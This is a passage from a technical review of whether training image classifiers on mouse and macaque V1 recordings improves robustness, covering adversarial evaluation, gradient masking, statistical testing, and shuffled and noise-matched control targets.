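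Decision-based attacks need only the network's chosen label. The Boundary Attack starts from a heavily altered image that the network already mislabels, then moves it towards the original in small steps while keeping the label wrong. It uses no gradients, so it is a useful check on PGD. However, it needs many steps, and stopping early makes a network look more robust than it is.

Even PGD often overstates robustness. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced many failures to its fixed step size and to cross-entropy, the usual classification loss. Their ensemble, AutoAttack, contains four attacks:

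- a version of PGD that starts with large steps and halves them when progress stalls
- the same method with a different loss, aimed at specific wrong labels
- FAB, which searches for the smallest perturbation that crosses the boundary between two labels
- Square Attack, which tries random square-shaped changes and uses no gradients

Under AutoAttack, an image counts as robustly classified only if all four attacks fail. When Croce and Hein retested more than 50 classifiers with it, robust accuracy was lower than the original papers reported in all but two cases, and more than 10% lower for 13 models.

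RobustBench uses AutoAttack for its leaderboard and also accepts attacks designed for a particular defence. In *MeanSparse*, Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024) modified an adversarially trained network and raised the leaderboard's record for robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 73.71% to 75.28%. The average in Bunzel's survey was 53.44%.

The attack size behind these figures, 8/255 in L∞, is too large for comparing co-trained networks with their controls. Perturbations with an L∞ size of 0.0034 or less, about a ninth of 8/255, fooled Li and colleagues' co-trained network on half the images. At 8/255, the leaderboard's limit, all the networks would probably score near zero, hiding any difference between targets. It would be more informative to test several smaller sizes or report the median size of the smallest perturbation that fools each network.

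### Masked gradients

Gradient-based attacks can also miss nearby adversarial examples because the gradient does not lead to them. This is called gradient masking, and it makes a fragile network look robust. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from a leading machine-learning conference and found that seven relied on gradient masking. The paper's adapted attacks defeated six of the seven completely and the other partly.

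Masking can arise by accident. A classifier turns its raw scores into probabilities, and the gradient of the cross-entropy loss shrinks as the probability of the correct label approaches 1. If there are two labels and the correct one's raw score is 10 points higher, the other label has a probability of about 0.00005, and the gradient is small but usable. Multiplying all the scores by 20 changes no decision, but the other label's probability falls to about 10⁻⁸⁷, which ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. The gradient is then zero too, so PGD has no direction to step in. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) found zero gradients of this kind in overconfident ballot classifiers that had no special defence.

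A matching loss may change how confident a classifier is, so gradient masking could affect a co-trained network and its control differently. AutoAttack reduces this problem because its alternative loss divides one difference between scores by another, so multiplying all the scores by the same factor doesn't change the loss.

Athalye and colleagues list five warning signs:

- one-step attacks succeed more often than iterated ones
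- attacks without access to gradients succeed more often than white-box attacks
- attacks with no size limit do not reach 100% success
- random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradient-based attacks miss
- raising the size limit does not raise the success rate

A network can have masked gradients and show none of these signs, as *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated with a counterexample. More direct checks examine the gradient itself. *DRIFT* (2025) compares the slope the gradient predicts in a random direction v with the measured slope, [L(x + ηv) − L(x − ηv)]/2η, for several small step sizes η. If the two agree, the gradient is numerically correct nearby, though it may still be a poor guide further away. *Keep It Real* (2025) replaces the attack's gradient with random noise. If the attack does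 about as well with noise, the real gradient was not helping it.

Researchers can also plot the loss around an image. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) found a loss surface so spiky that simple gradient descent was unlikely to find adversarial examples.

Researchers should run these checks at every regularization strength they report. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of robustness testing, describes evidence that some training settings trigger masking in a variant of adversarial training. In a sweep, masking could look like a sudden gain in robustness at high α.

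### Seeds and statistical tests

A claim about a training method has to hold when the network is trained again, so the unit of replication is the training run. Testing one network on 10,000 images measures its accuracy with a standard error of about half a percentage point, but does not show how much another run would differ. Repeating an attack on the same network does not add replicates either. Training with many seeds does not capture variation between animals if every run uses a target from the same ones, so generalizing to other animals requires separate targets from several animals.

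Using the same seeds for every target makes comparisons more precise, because networks with the same seed share some of the variation between runs. Jain and colleagues did this with ten seeds and used paired t-tests. A paired t-test takes the difference d between two networks for each seed, then divides the average difference d̄ by its standard error: t = d̄/(s/√n), where s is the standard deviation of the differences and n is the number of seeds.

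Testing many corruptions separately makes false positives more likely. With 19 independent tests at the 5% level and no real effects, the chance of at least one false positive is 62%. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is no larger than 0.05 × rank/19, and counts that result and all those before it as significant. Four of Jain and colleagues' comparisons between VICReg training and the baseline had p-values of 0.00005, 0.001, 0.005 and 0.005. The fourth threshold is 0.0105, so all four were significant. Only two would have been significant under a Bonferroni correction, which requires every p-value to be below 0.05/19, or 0.0026.

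A common mistake is to show that the neural target beats the baseline significantly, that the shuffled target does not, and then to conclude that the neural target beats the shuffled one. Invented accuracies on noisy images, for five shared seeds, show what can go wrong:

| Seed | Baseline | Neural | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 40 | 31 |
| 2 | 33 | 38 | 40 |
| 3 | 29 | 38 | 38 |
| 4 | 31 | 37 | 31 |
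| 5 | 32 | 42 | 40 |
| Mean | 31 | 39 | 36 |

The neural target beats the baseline by 8 points (t = 7.6, p = 0.002). The shuffled target beats it by 5, which is just short of significant (t = 2.7, p = 0.056). The neural target beats the shuffled target by 3 points, which is far from significant (t = 1.5, p = 0.21). Only this last comparison tests whether the correct pairing of images and responses matters, and here it is inconclusive.

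### The share of gain reproduced

A significance test does not show how much of the neural gain a control accounts for. The share of gain reproduced does:

share = (control − baseline)/(neural − baseline).

A share of 0 means the control adds no robustness over the baseline, and a share of 1 means it adds as much as the neural target does. The share is negative if the control makes the network less robust than the baseline, and above 1 if it adds more robustness than the neural target does. In the invented five-seed example, the share is (36 − 31)/(39 − 31) = 0.625.

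The estimated share of the neural gain that the shuffled control reproduces is very uncertain. Fieller's method, which computes a confidence interval for a ratio of two averages and accounts for the shared seeds, gives a 95% interval of −3% to 138%. The interval contains 0% because the shuffled gain is not significant, and it contains 100% because the difference between the neural and shuffled gains is not significant. Twenty seeds with the same averages and spread would narrow the interval to 38–88%, enough to conclude that the control reproduces some but not all of the gain. Averaging the five seeds' separate shares is unreliable because a seed with a small neural gain can produce an enormous ratio. The share is useful only if the neural gain is clearly above zero.

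The share also depends on how researchers match strength across targets. In the invented sweep, it is 267% when every target uses α = 10, 71% when all are compared at a clean accuracy of 90%, and 73% when each uses its best setting. Researchers who report a share therefore need to state the matching rule and the robustness measure as well.

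## Shuffling which response belongs to which image

A shuffled control can break the link between responses and images in several ways, each preserving different properties of the recordings. The choice of method affects what the result means, but papers often describe the procedure in a single phrase.

### What shuffling keeps and destroys

Suppose we have four photographs, two of beaches (images 1 and 2) and two of forests (images 3 and 4). The neurons respond similarly to the two beaches, and similarly to the two forests. The table gives a made-up similarity for each pair of images, before shuffling and after each of two kinds of shuffle.

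| Pair | Original | Responses to 2 and 3 swapped | Single entries scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 (beaches) | 0.8 | −0.9 | 0.8 |
| 1 and 3 | −0.9 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 1 and 4 | −0.9 | −0.9 | −0.9 |
| 2 and 3 | −0.9 | −0.9 | −0.9 |
| 2 and 4 | −0.9 | 0.8 | −0.9 |
| 3 and 4 (forests) | 0.8 | −0.9 | −0.9 |
| Eigenvalues | 3.6, 0.2, 0.2, 0 | 3.6, 0.2, 0.2, 0 | 2.92, 1.90, 0.11, −0.93 |

Swapping the responses to images 2 and 3 exchanges rows 2 and 3 of the similarity matrix S, and likewise its columns. For any reassignment, the new matrix is PSPᵀ, where the permutation matrix P records which response went to which image. This only relabels the images, so it doesn't change the eigenvalues, which show how the responses spread over independent dimensions. In the example, the largest eigenvalue is 3.6 out of a total of 4, so 90% of the total lies along one dimension, which separates beaches from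 forests. After the swap, 90% still lies along one dimension, but each of the two groups it separates contains a beach and a forest.

Shuffling also preserves the correlations between neurons, because all the neurons' responses to an image are reassigned together. But it removes each neuron's sensitivity to specific image features, as Pirlot and colleagues wrote of their own shuffled control.

Scrambling single entries instead randomly reassigns the six similarity values to pairs of images, which preserves only the values' distribution. No set of responses may be able to produce the resulting matrix. In the last column of the table, images 2 and 3 each have a similarity of 0.8 with image 1. A cosine of 0.8 corresponds to an angle of 37 degrees, so the responses to images 2 and 3 can be at most 74 degrees apart. Their similarity must therefore be at least 0.28, but in the scrambled matrix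 it is −0.9. Of the 15 ways to place the two values of 0.8, 12 are impossible for this reason.

The negative eigenvalue shows the same problem. For any weights xᵢ, the quantity xᵀSx is the squared length of the vector Σxᵢeᵢ, where eᵢ is the unit response vector for image i. A squared length cannot be negative, so a matrix computed from real responses never has a negative eigenvalue. Scrambling a large matrix almost always creates many negative eigenvalues. If the similarities for 5,000 images had a standard deviation of 0.2, the lowest eigenvalue after scrambling would be near 1 − 2 × 0.2 × √5000, or about −27, according to random matrix theory. A network could never match such a target, even by averaging several layers, because a weighted average of matrices with no negative eigenvalues has none either.

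Researchers can also randomly shuffle each neuron's responses across images, independently of the other neurons, before computing the similarities. This preserves each neuron's distribution of responses but destroys the correlations between neurons. The resulting matrix is valid, but nearly all its values are close to zero. With 8,000 equally weighted neurons, the standard deviation of these values would be about 0.01. A network trained on this target might differ from the co-trained one partly because the similarities have a narrower spread, as well as because they belong to the wrong images.

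### How a shuffled target can do harm

After the swap in the example, the network has to represent two similar beaches as near opposites. The distance between two unit vectors with similarity s is √(2 − 2s), which is 0.63 for a similarity of 0.8 and 1.95 for −0.9. If the layer matches its target exactly, its output has to change about three times as much between the two photographs as before the swap. The network therefore has to be more sensitive to small differences between images, which makes it less robust.

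This matters for the mouse target because its similarities correlate strongly with pixel similarities. Attias and colleagues suggest that networks trained on their pixel-based target learn to treat very similar images as small perturbations of one another. If the mouse target works the same way, shuffling removes this useful training and also teaches the network to treat similar images as different.

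With thousands of images, the typical effect is milder than in the example. Shuffling gives each pair of lookalikes a random similarity from the matrix, and these similarities average close to zero. At a similarity of 0, the distance between the two vectors is 1.41, a little more than twice the original 0.63.

The harm also depends on how much of the shuffled target the network can learn. Li and colleagues trained for 40 epochs and passed as many images through the matching loss as through the classification loss. With the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, that is about a million pairs, at most 8% of the 12.5 million in the matrix, but each of the 5,000 mouse images appeared about 400 times. If whole responses had been shuffled among the images, the network could have gradually memorized where each image belonged relative to the others. When the matrix entries are scrambled individually,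 an image's similarity to 400 others is almost no help in predicting its similarity to the next one, so the network could do no better on unseen pairs than give them all roughly the average similarity.

A comparison between neural and shuffled targets therefore mixes the benefit of the correct pairing with the harm of the wrong one. Suppose adding any matching loss improves accuracy on noisy images by 6 points, the correct pairing adds 4 more, and a wrong pairing removes 3. Accuracy then rises by 10 points with the neural target and by 3 with the shuffled target. The shuffled target reproduces only 30% of the neural target's gain, although the generic benefit of adding a matching loss accounts for 60% of it.

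A constant target can help separate the two effects. It sets every similarity between different images to the same value, such as 0, so it contains neither true nor false information about which images are alike. If a network trained on the shuffled target does worse than one trained on the constant target, the wrong pairing or the spread of the shuffled values is probably harmful.

### Gentler shuffles

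Shuffling within a class swaps responses only between images with the same label, such as two photographs of dogs. It preserves the average relationships between classes but scrambles the differences among images within each class. If a network trained on this target is as robust as one trained on the original, the gain doesn't depend on how the brain distinguishes one dog from another.

Shuffling within classes suits brain areas whose responses group images by object. In V1, responses to two dogs in different poses may be no more alike than responses to a dog and a car, so shuffling within classes could disrupt the matrix almost as much as a full shuffle. Shuffling among images with similar pixels would disrupt it less. In the four-image example, swapping the two beaches leaves the matrix unchanged. With real recordings the matrix would change slightly, and the control would test whether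 those finer differences matter.

Researchers can also shuffle the responses to only some of the images. Reassigning 20% of the responses leaves both responses correct in 64% of pairs (0.8 × 0.8), and reassigning half leaves 25%. Plotting robustness against the proportion shuffled shows whether the gain shrinks gradually towards the gain from the constant target or falls below it.

Researchers can also leave pairs of similar-looking images out of the matching loss for both the neural and the shuffled networks, so that the shuffled target can't directly push those images apart. If the neural target's advantage shrinks, much of it came from those pairs, either because the neural target kept them together or because the shuffled target separated them.

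With a denoising model, it also matters whether the shuffle comes before or after denoising. Shuffling the model's predictions completely breaks their link to the images. Shuffling the recordings before fitting the model leaves predictions that still depend on the image, as an untrained model's would, so this control tests what the model itself contributes. *Probing Human Visual Robustness with Neurally-Guided Deep Neural Networks* (2024) describes both kinds of control for networks guided by human brain data. In the mouse and macaque studies below, the shuffle came after denoising.

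### Mouse V1

Li and colleagues compared four versions of a ResNet-18 trained on grayscale CIFAR-10. One had no matching loss, one matched the denoised mouse similarity matrix, and one matched a shuffled version of that matrix. The fourth matched similarities from a layer of a VGG-19 already trained on ImageNet. They chose that layer because earlier work had found it the most similar to V1, though that work used macaques rather than mice.

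They first added Gaussian noise to the test images and tested networks from five training runs for each target. At the highest noise level, the network trained on the mouse target labelled about 50% of images correctly, compared with about 20% for the network without a matching loss. The mouse-target network was slightly less accurate on clean images. The shuffled and VGG targets also made the network more robust to noise, but neither helped as much as the mouse target. A ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, was also most robust with the mouse target, less robust with the shuffled target and least robust with no target.

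The adversarial test searched for the smallest perturbation that changed the network's label for each of 1,000 images. For L∞, it used PGD with step sizes from 0.000001 to 1 and up to 200 steps. For L2, it used a version of the Boundary Attack that follows the network's gradients along the border between two labels. The table gives the median perturbation on a 0-to-1 pixel scale and the share of the mouse gain that each control reproduced.

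| Target | Median L∞ | Share of gain | Median L2 | Share of gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0025 | – | 0.09 | – |
| Shuffled | 0.0030 | 56% | 0.11 | 50% |
| VGG-19 layer | 0.0028 | 33% | 0.11 | 50% |
| Mouse V1 | 0.0034 | 100% | 0.13 | 100% |

The shuffled target therefore reproduced about half of the gain in adversarial robustness without any correct information about which images the mice saw. This share is calculated from rounded figures, so it could be anywhere from 44% to 67% for L∞ and from 25% to 75% for L2, and variation between training runs could widen those ranges. If the wrong pairing also reduced robustness, the part of the gain that doesn't depend on correct pairing could be larger.

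The remaining half is evidence that the correct pairing matters, but fitting the images is not enough to make a target useful. The VGG target fits them, yet it helped no more than the shuffled target in L2 and less in L∞. VGG-19 is an ordinary classifier, so its similarities may partly reflect fragile features that the new network would have learned anyway.

The VGG result may also be weak because the VGG target constrained the network less. Li and colleagues gave one regularization strength for these experiments, α = 20, and did not describe tuning it for each target. The shuffled matrix does not have this problem, because both ways of shuffling a finished matrix preserve the spread of its values.

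After submitting the paper, Li and colleagues tested newer versions of the untreated, shuffled and mouse-trained networks, but not the VGG one. The new mouse target gave even more weight to reliable neurons. They used seven kinds of attack and ran each five times at every setting. For each image they kept the smallest successful perturbation, then averaged the sizes of these perturbations over 1,000 images. They measured size by L2 and L∞, as before, and by L1 (the sum of the absolute changes) and L0 (the number of values changed).

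The supplement reports the outcome inconsistently. Its text describes a marked increase in robustness over both the untreated and shuffled networks for L1, L2 and L∞, and no difference for L0. The figure caption instead lists L0, L1 and L∞. The advantage over shuffling probably holds for L1 and L∞, which appear in both.

The disagreement over L0 matters because Li and colleagues used that result to argue against gradient masking. They reasoned that if masked gradients had protected the mouse-trained network, L0 attacks should have been less effective against it too, but that these attacks worked equally well on all three networks. The argument fails if the caption is right. Even if the text is right, the result doesn't rule out masking, because masking could affect some attacks more than others.

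The paper does not state how Li and colleagues shuffled the matrix. They call the target a "shuffled" matrix in some places and a "random similarity matrix" in another. They released the code as a Docker image, a package containing the programs and trained networks, so settling the question would mean inspecting the code there. The answer changes what the half share means:

- If they moved whole responses, the shuffled target kept the eigenvalues of the mouse matrix. The half share could then come from the overall shape of the mouse responses, such as how many dimensions they occupy.
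- If they scrambled single entries, only the distribution of similarity values survived. The half share would then be closer to the effect of adding any extra loss.

In 2023, Li and colleagues found a larger gain in robustness when they attacked a mouse-trained ResNet-18 and a baseline, aiming for a randomly chosen wrong label for each image. The L∞ perturbation needed to fool the network on half the images was 1.25/255 for the baseline and 2.89/255 for the mouse-trained network, an increase of 131%. In the 2019 experiment, the median rose by 36%. The absolute sizes are not comparable between the two studies, because reaching a particular wrong label usually takes a larger change than reaching the nearest one. Neither the main results of the 2023 study nor the comparison of pixel and mouse targets by Attias and colleagues includes a shuffled network. The half share found with the earlier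 shuffled control may therefore not apply to the more robust networks.

### Macaque V1

Safarani and colleagues trained VGG-19 on a grayscale version of Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes of 64-by-64-pixel images. They compared the network whose readout predicted denoised macaque responses with a baseline trained only to classify clean images. They also trained a control to predict the same responses shuffled across images, to test whether the macaque target does more than add noise to training. Finally, they compared it with a network trained on corrupted images, which they called the "Oracle", and a network that matched responses predicted from the Oracle.

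They tested the networks on 14 of the 15 common corruptions, leaving out glass blur because it was slow to compute. For each corruption, they averaged a network's accuracy over five levels of severity and divided it by the baseline's. The robustness score is the average of these 14 ratios, so the baseline scores 100%.

| Network | Accuracy on clean images | Robustness score |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 49.26% | 100% |
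| Macaque V1 | 46.28% | 118% |
| Shuffled | 44.70% | 98% |

The macaque network was more robust than the baseline on nine of the 14 corruptions. Most of the improvement in its average score came from the noise, blur and digital groups. It did no better than the baseline on the weather group, which includes fog and snow.

By this score, the shuffled target reproduced none of the gain, with a share of −11%. But the score does not account for the shuffled network's accuracy on clean images, which fell by 4.6 points, much more than variation between training runs would explain. The network kept only 91% of the baseline's accuracy on clean images but 98% of the baseline's accuracy on corrupted ones.

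Dividing each robustness score by the network's relative clean accuracy gives about 108% for the shuffled network and 126% for the macaque network, so the shuffled network's gain is roughly 31% of the macaque network's. This correction is crude, and the scores and clean accuracies come from different numbers of runs, but it suggests that the shuffled target both harmed classification and made the network lose a smaller fraction of its accuracy when images were damaged. The macaque network scores higher with or without the correction.

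The mouse and macaque studies differ in too many ways to show why shuffling helped in one and not in the other, but the matching method is a plausible reason. When the responses are shuffled, a readout can predict each neuron's average response for every image. Short of memorizing the responses, that is the best possible prediction, and it requires no change in the layer underneath. Similarity matching has no readout that can adjust in the layer's place, so even a meaningless similarity matrix changes how similarly the layer represents different images.

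The learned balance between the two losses could weaken the shuffled control further. If the network can explain 80% of the variance in correctly paired responses and none of it in shuffled ones, the learned weight on the matching loss is a fifth as large for the shuffled responses. Training on shuffled responses still changed the network, as its lower clean accuracy shows. The network may have memorized some of the responses, or the unpredictable target may have added noise to its weight updates.

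Safarani and colleagues say they shuffled responses "across images for all neurons", which could mean one random order shared by all the neurons or a separate order for each. The documentation of sinzlab's *neural_cotraining* (2021), the code released with the study, is no more specific. The ambiguity probably matters less here than in the mouse study, because in either case a readout that can't predict the responses does best by outputting each neuron's average. It would matter if the network memorized the responses, because a shared order preserves the correlations between neurons, which make the responses easier to store.

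Safarani and colleagues also tested whether networks that predict V1 better are more robust. They trained 60 networks with different proportions of neural data, then used a linear regression to predict robustness from V1 prediction and clean accuracy. With correctly paired responses, the coefficient for V1 prediction was 54.72, so networks that explained another 10% of the variance in V1 tended to score about 5.5 points higher on robustness at the same clean accuracy. With shuffled responses, the coefficient was only 0.26. This supports a role for correct pairing, but the two coefficients are hard to compare if the shuffled networks all predicted V1 poorly. Changing the proportion of neural data may also have affected robustness and V1 prediction separately.

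To see what the macaque network had learned, they searched for images of limited contrast that best recreated the activity of the co-trained layer. These images show which parts of a picture the layer is most sensitive to. For 70 photographs, the macaque network's images had more contrast than the baseline's or the Oracle's in regions likely to attract a person's gaze. That comparison did not include the shuffled network, so it can't show whether the effect depends on pairing each response with the correct image.

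Safarani and colleagues did not test adversarial attacks. Li and colleagues did in 2023, using a VGG-19 trained on macaque neural recordings. The L∞ perturbation needed to fool it on half the images was 2.46/255, 34% larger than the 1.84/255 for a baseline. The main results again include no network trained on shuffled responses, so we don't know how much of the increase depends on matching each response to the correct image.

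## Replacing the recordings with matched noise

Shuffled targets are still real brain responses, and pairing them with the wrong images can make a network less robust. A noise-matched control avoids both problems by using random numbers adjusted to match only chosen statistics of the recordings, such as the average response or the correlations between neurons.

### Four levels of matching

For each image in a recording of N neurons, let z be a new vector of N independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each level of matching transforms z differently. The last column gives the standard deviation of the cosine similarities between images for 100 neurons, after centring.

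| Statistics matched | Noise response to one image | Spread of similarities |
|---|---|---|
| None (standard normal) | z | 0.10 |
| Overall mean μ and standard deviation σ | μ + σz | 0.10 |
| Mean and covariance matrix Σ | μ + Lz, where LLᵀ = Σ | 0.25 |
| Eigenvalues of Σ only | QΛ^½z, where Λ holds the eigenvalues and Q is a random rotation | 0.25 |

The covariance matrix describes how strongly each pair of neurons varies together. Its eigenvalues show how much of the variation lies along each independent direction, but not which neurons contribute to it. The last two rows assume that the nth eigenvalue is proportional to 1/n. Recordings from mouse V1 roughly follow this pattern, and they inspired *On 1/n neural representation and robustness* (Nassar, Sokol and colleagues, 2020).

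All four recipes draw new numbers for each image, so the noise contains no information about which images are alike. More elaborate recipes can reintroduce that information. Neuroscientists often test their findings on surrogate data with the same means and correlations as the recordings, as *Neural ensemble dynamics in dorsal motor cortex during speech* explains. One version, which *Network dynamics underlying OFF responses in the auditory cortex* describes in full, can match covariances across times, neurons and stimuli. In an image experiment, the covariances across stimuli are essentially the similarity matrix before normalization, so noise that matches them would give the network the information the control is meant to remove.

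### What an unstructured target requires

We can derive the 0.10 in the table from the cosine similarity of two independent noise vectors u and v, which is u · v/(‖u‖‖v‖). Since u is equally likely to point in any direction, we can rotate both vectors until v lies along the first axis. The similarity is then u₁/‖u‖, the first component of u divided by the length of u.

Positive and negative values are equally likely, so the average is 0. The squares of the N components of u/‖u‖ add up to 1 and have the same average, so each averages 1/N. The standard deviation of the similarity is therefore 1/√N, which is 0.1 for 100 neurons.

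*Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres* (Cai, Fan and Jiang, 2013) gives the probability density of the angle θ between two random N-dimensional vectors, which is proportional to (sin θ)^(N−2). With 100 neurons (N = 100), about 70% of pairs are within 6 degrees of a right angle.

A network can't predict the scatter around 0 from the images, so unless it memorizes individual pairs, the best it can do is give every pair a similarity of 0. Similarity matching with unstructured noise therefore pushes the network to represent every pair of images as unrelated, even two nearly identical photographs.

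Correlations between neurons increase the spread but leave the average at 0. If the covariance matrix has eigenvalues λₙ, the spread is about 1/√D, where D = (Σλₙ)²/Σλₙ² is the effective number of dimensions. With eigenvalues proportional to 1/n, 100 neurons have only about 16 effective dimensions, which gives the spread of 0.25 in the table. For 8,000 neurons, D is about 56 and the spread is 0.13.

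Under centred similarity matching, the four levels of matching reduce to two. Centring removes the mean and normalization removes the overall scale, so the first two rows of the table give the same target. The last two rows also give the same target, because rotating all the responses together doesn't change their similarities. Ordinary canonical correlation analysis gives the same result after any reversible linear transformation of the recordings, so all four levels are equivalent under it, provided no eigenvalue is zero. A covariance-matched control is stricter than standard normal noise only if the matching loss is sensitive to covariance.

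Making a layer's responses to different images unrelated may reduce robustness. Such a layer would vary about equally in every direction, so its eigenvalue spectrum would be flat. When Nassar and colleagues imposed a flat spectrum on the middle layer of a handwritten-digit classifier with three hidden layers, the network became less robust to adversarial attacks. A matching loss has a gentler effect, but the result is a reason not to treat unstructured noise as a neutral constraint.

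### Accuracy and wrong labels

Federer, Zylberberg and colleagues (2019) compared real, shuffled and random targets in *Improved object recognition using neural networks*, using recordings from macaque V1. Three anaesthetized monkeys viewed 270 natural images for a tenth of a second each, while electrodes recorded an average of 39 neurons at a time. The researchers trained CORnet-Z, a small network with four convolutional blocks named after V1, V2, V4 and IT, to classify CIFAR-100 images.

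They matched cosine similarities at the V1 block for only the first 10 of 100 epochs. During those epochs, they adjusted the regularization strength to keep the matching loss at a tenth of the classification loss. This keeps a target from dominating training just because the network fits it badly.

Across ten random initializations, the V1 target raised accuracy from 46.5% to 49.7%. The shuffled target, which permuted each neuron's responses independently, did almost as well. Random numbers drawn from a normal distribution with the recordings' overall mean (0.495) and standard deviation (0.582) gave a smaller gain. Numbers with the same standard deviation but a mean of 5 performed worst of the four targets.

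The networks' mistakes followed a similar pattern. CIFAR-100 groups its classes into broader categories such as small mammals, and confusing a mouse with a hamster is a milder error than confusing it with a skyscraper. The share of errors in which the network chose a wrong class from the right category was 22.8% for the baseline, 23.9% for both the V1 and shuffled targets, 23.7% for the noise with V1's mean and 22.6% for the noise with a mean of 5.

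Federer and colleagues also mislabelled 10% to 50% of the training images. Networks trained with the V1 target were more accurate on correctly labelled test images than networks trained without it. With 10% of the images mislabelled, they also tested the random targets, and networks trained with the targets that matched the V1 statistics again beat the baseline. Neither benefit therefore required correctly paired recordings. The study did not test damaged images or adversarial attacks, so it doesn't show whether noise can replace recordings for those kinds of robustness.

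They concluded that a target works only if its statistics resemble V1's. A simpler explanation for the ranking is that they did not centre the responses before computing similarities. For N-dimensional noise vectors with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the dot product of two vectors averages Nμ² and the squared length averages N(μ² + σ²). The average similarity is therefore about μ²/(μ² + σ²), which is 0.42 for the noise with V1's mean and 0.99 for the noise with a mean of 5. The target with a mean of 5 pushed the network to represent all images as nearly identical, which would hurt almost any classifier.

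Shuffling each neuron separately keeps that neuron's average response, so it roughly preserves the average similarity of the real matrix, while noise with one mean for all neurons does not. The average level of similarity alone could therefore produce the order of targets that Federer and colleagues found. Training with a constant target set to the real matrix's average would test this.

The accuracy gain also depended on the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight updates. Without any matching loss, switching from plain gradient descent to Adam raised baseline accuracy from 46.5% to 49.2%. The V1 target added only 0.9 points with Adam, compared with 3.2 with gradient descent. Much of the original gain may therefore have come from making up for slow or poorly tuned training.

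A meaningless target may help a network early in training. Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2020) showed in *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* that training on random labels aligns a network's first-layer weights with the main patterns of variation in small image patches. In some settings, networks pretrained this way learned a new set of images faster. Ten early epochs of matching noise might have a similar effect. However, the pretrained networks in their main example ended with lower accuracy on real labels, so faster learning can't fully explain the gain in CORnet-Z.

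### Four targets under DCCA

Pirlot and colleagues used the same network and recordings from the same V1 experiment, but replaced similarity matching with DCCA. They included responses to gratings (striped patterns) as well as natural images, 956 images in all, and averaged the responses over 20 presentations of each image. They reduced each of the ten recording sessions to 80 principal components, the directions of greatest variation, giving 800 numbers per image. The training loss was λL_DCCA + (1 − λ)L_task. They trained five networks for 100 epochs at each value of λ.

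Accuracy on CIFAR-100 was 47.4% without neural data and 52.3% with it, at λ = 0.5. Accuracy at naming the broader category rose from 59% to 64.5%. The gain was much smaller in ResNet-50, a larger network. The best setting there raised accuracy from 68.1% to 68.6%, and strong regularization lowered it.

They then replaced the recordings with three control targets. The first assigned the responses to the wrong images ("shuffled"), the second used normal random numbers with the recordings' mean and standard deviation ("V1 statistics"), and the third used standard normal numbers. The best networks trained on shuffled responses came within 0.4 points of those trained on the real recordings, reproducing at least 92% of the accuracy gain. Both kinds of noise performed similarly. From highest to lowest accuracy, the targets were neural, shuffled, V1 statistics and standard normal.

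Pirlot and colleagues noted that this order runs from most to least brain-like. The ranking is only suggestive, because chance would produce it one time in 24 if all four targets were equally good. The order of the last two targets is also hard to explain by their content, because the V1-statistics noise is standard normal noise with a different mean and scale. The first layer of the small network that processes the brain data can undo that shift and scaling. Any difference between the two noise targets therefore reflects chance or how easily that network trains, and its size is a rough guide to how seriously to take the other small differences.

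DCCA also makes it easy to fit noise. A linear combination of 800 random numbers per image can reproduce any pattern across 956 images with an expected R² of 800/955, or 84%. The brain-side network has three layers of 1,024 units and trains on each image about 2,000 times, so it could memorize the rest. It could learn to turn the noise into whatever the classifier's V1 layer already represents, instead of forcing the layer to represent something new. It has nearly as much freedom with real recordings, which could explain why the four targets gave such similar accuracy.

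With all four targets, the classification loss also has half its usual weight, because λ = 0.5. DCCA acts only on the V1 layer and its own small networks, so under plain gradient descent the later layers train as if the learning rate had been halved. The Adam result shows that CORnet-Z's accuracy on CIFAR-100 is sensitive to such details.

The training curves give mixed evidence for this explanation. At high values of λ, the networks fell behind the baseline and then overtook it, as expected if they learned more slowly, but networks at λ = 0.5 were ahead from early in training. Training a baseline with the classification loss multiplied by 1 − λ and no matching loss would show whether the explanation is correct.

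### Adversarial attacks on the same networks

Pirlot and colleagues attacked the networks with FGSM. The neural and shuffled networks had almost the same accuracy on clean images, but the neural ones were more robust. Both were more robust than the baseline up to an attack strength of 0.75. Above that, the neural ones remained slightly better than the baseline, while the shuffled ones fell below it. Pirlot and colleagues concluded that the brain's "detailed image representations" provide some protection beyond the effect of their statistics.

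That comparison used λ = 0.5 for the neural target and λ = 0.75 for the shuffled one, the values that gave each target the best accuracy. The shuffled networks therefore trained with half as much weight on classification and a stronger matching loss. Either difference could affect robustness, and the most accurate setting may not be the most robust. The paper's supplement also lists 0.75 as the best value for every target, which is inconsistent with the choice of 0.5 for the neural one.

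The supplement's attack comparison is more useful because it includes both noise targets and appears to use λ = 0.75 throughout. The neural target again did best at low attack strengths, so its advantage probably doesn't depend on the unequal settings. Since the noise targets it beat contain no mispaired responses, the harm from wrong pairing can't fully explain its lead over the shuffled target.

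Standard normal noise overtook the neural target at higher attack strengths. According to the figure caption, the crossover is "at around 2.5", but all four targets stay above the baseline only up to 0.5. If 2.5 is correct, the noise overtook the recordings only at strengths where the images are unrecognizable and robustness hardly matters. If it is a misprint for 0.25, the noise outperformed the recordings at strengths where the method was still useful.

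Both kinds of noise also made networks more robust than the shuffled recordings did as attacks grew stronger. Pirlot and colleagues suspected that mispaired recordings interfere with the representation the network is forming of each image. This fits the idea that shuffling itself does harm, which makes noise the better estimate of what a generic constraint contributes.

The evidence that real pairing adds robustness is still weak. FGSM is a one-step attack, so it may miss more adversarial examples in one kind of network than in another. Each target also had only five seeds, and with groups that small, two averages must differ by about 1.5 standard deviations to reach p = 0.05 in an ordinary t-test. Pirlot and colleagues plotted standard deviations but did not test the difference. A retest with AutoAttack, at several values of λ for every target, would be much more convincing.

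Even a clear advantage for the real recordings over the controls would not show that the useful detail has to come from a brain, because none of the control targets fits the images.

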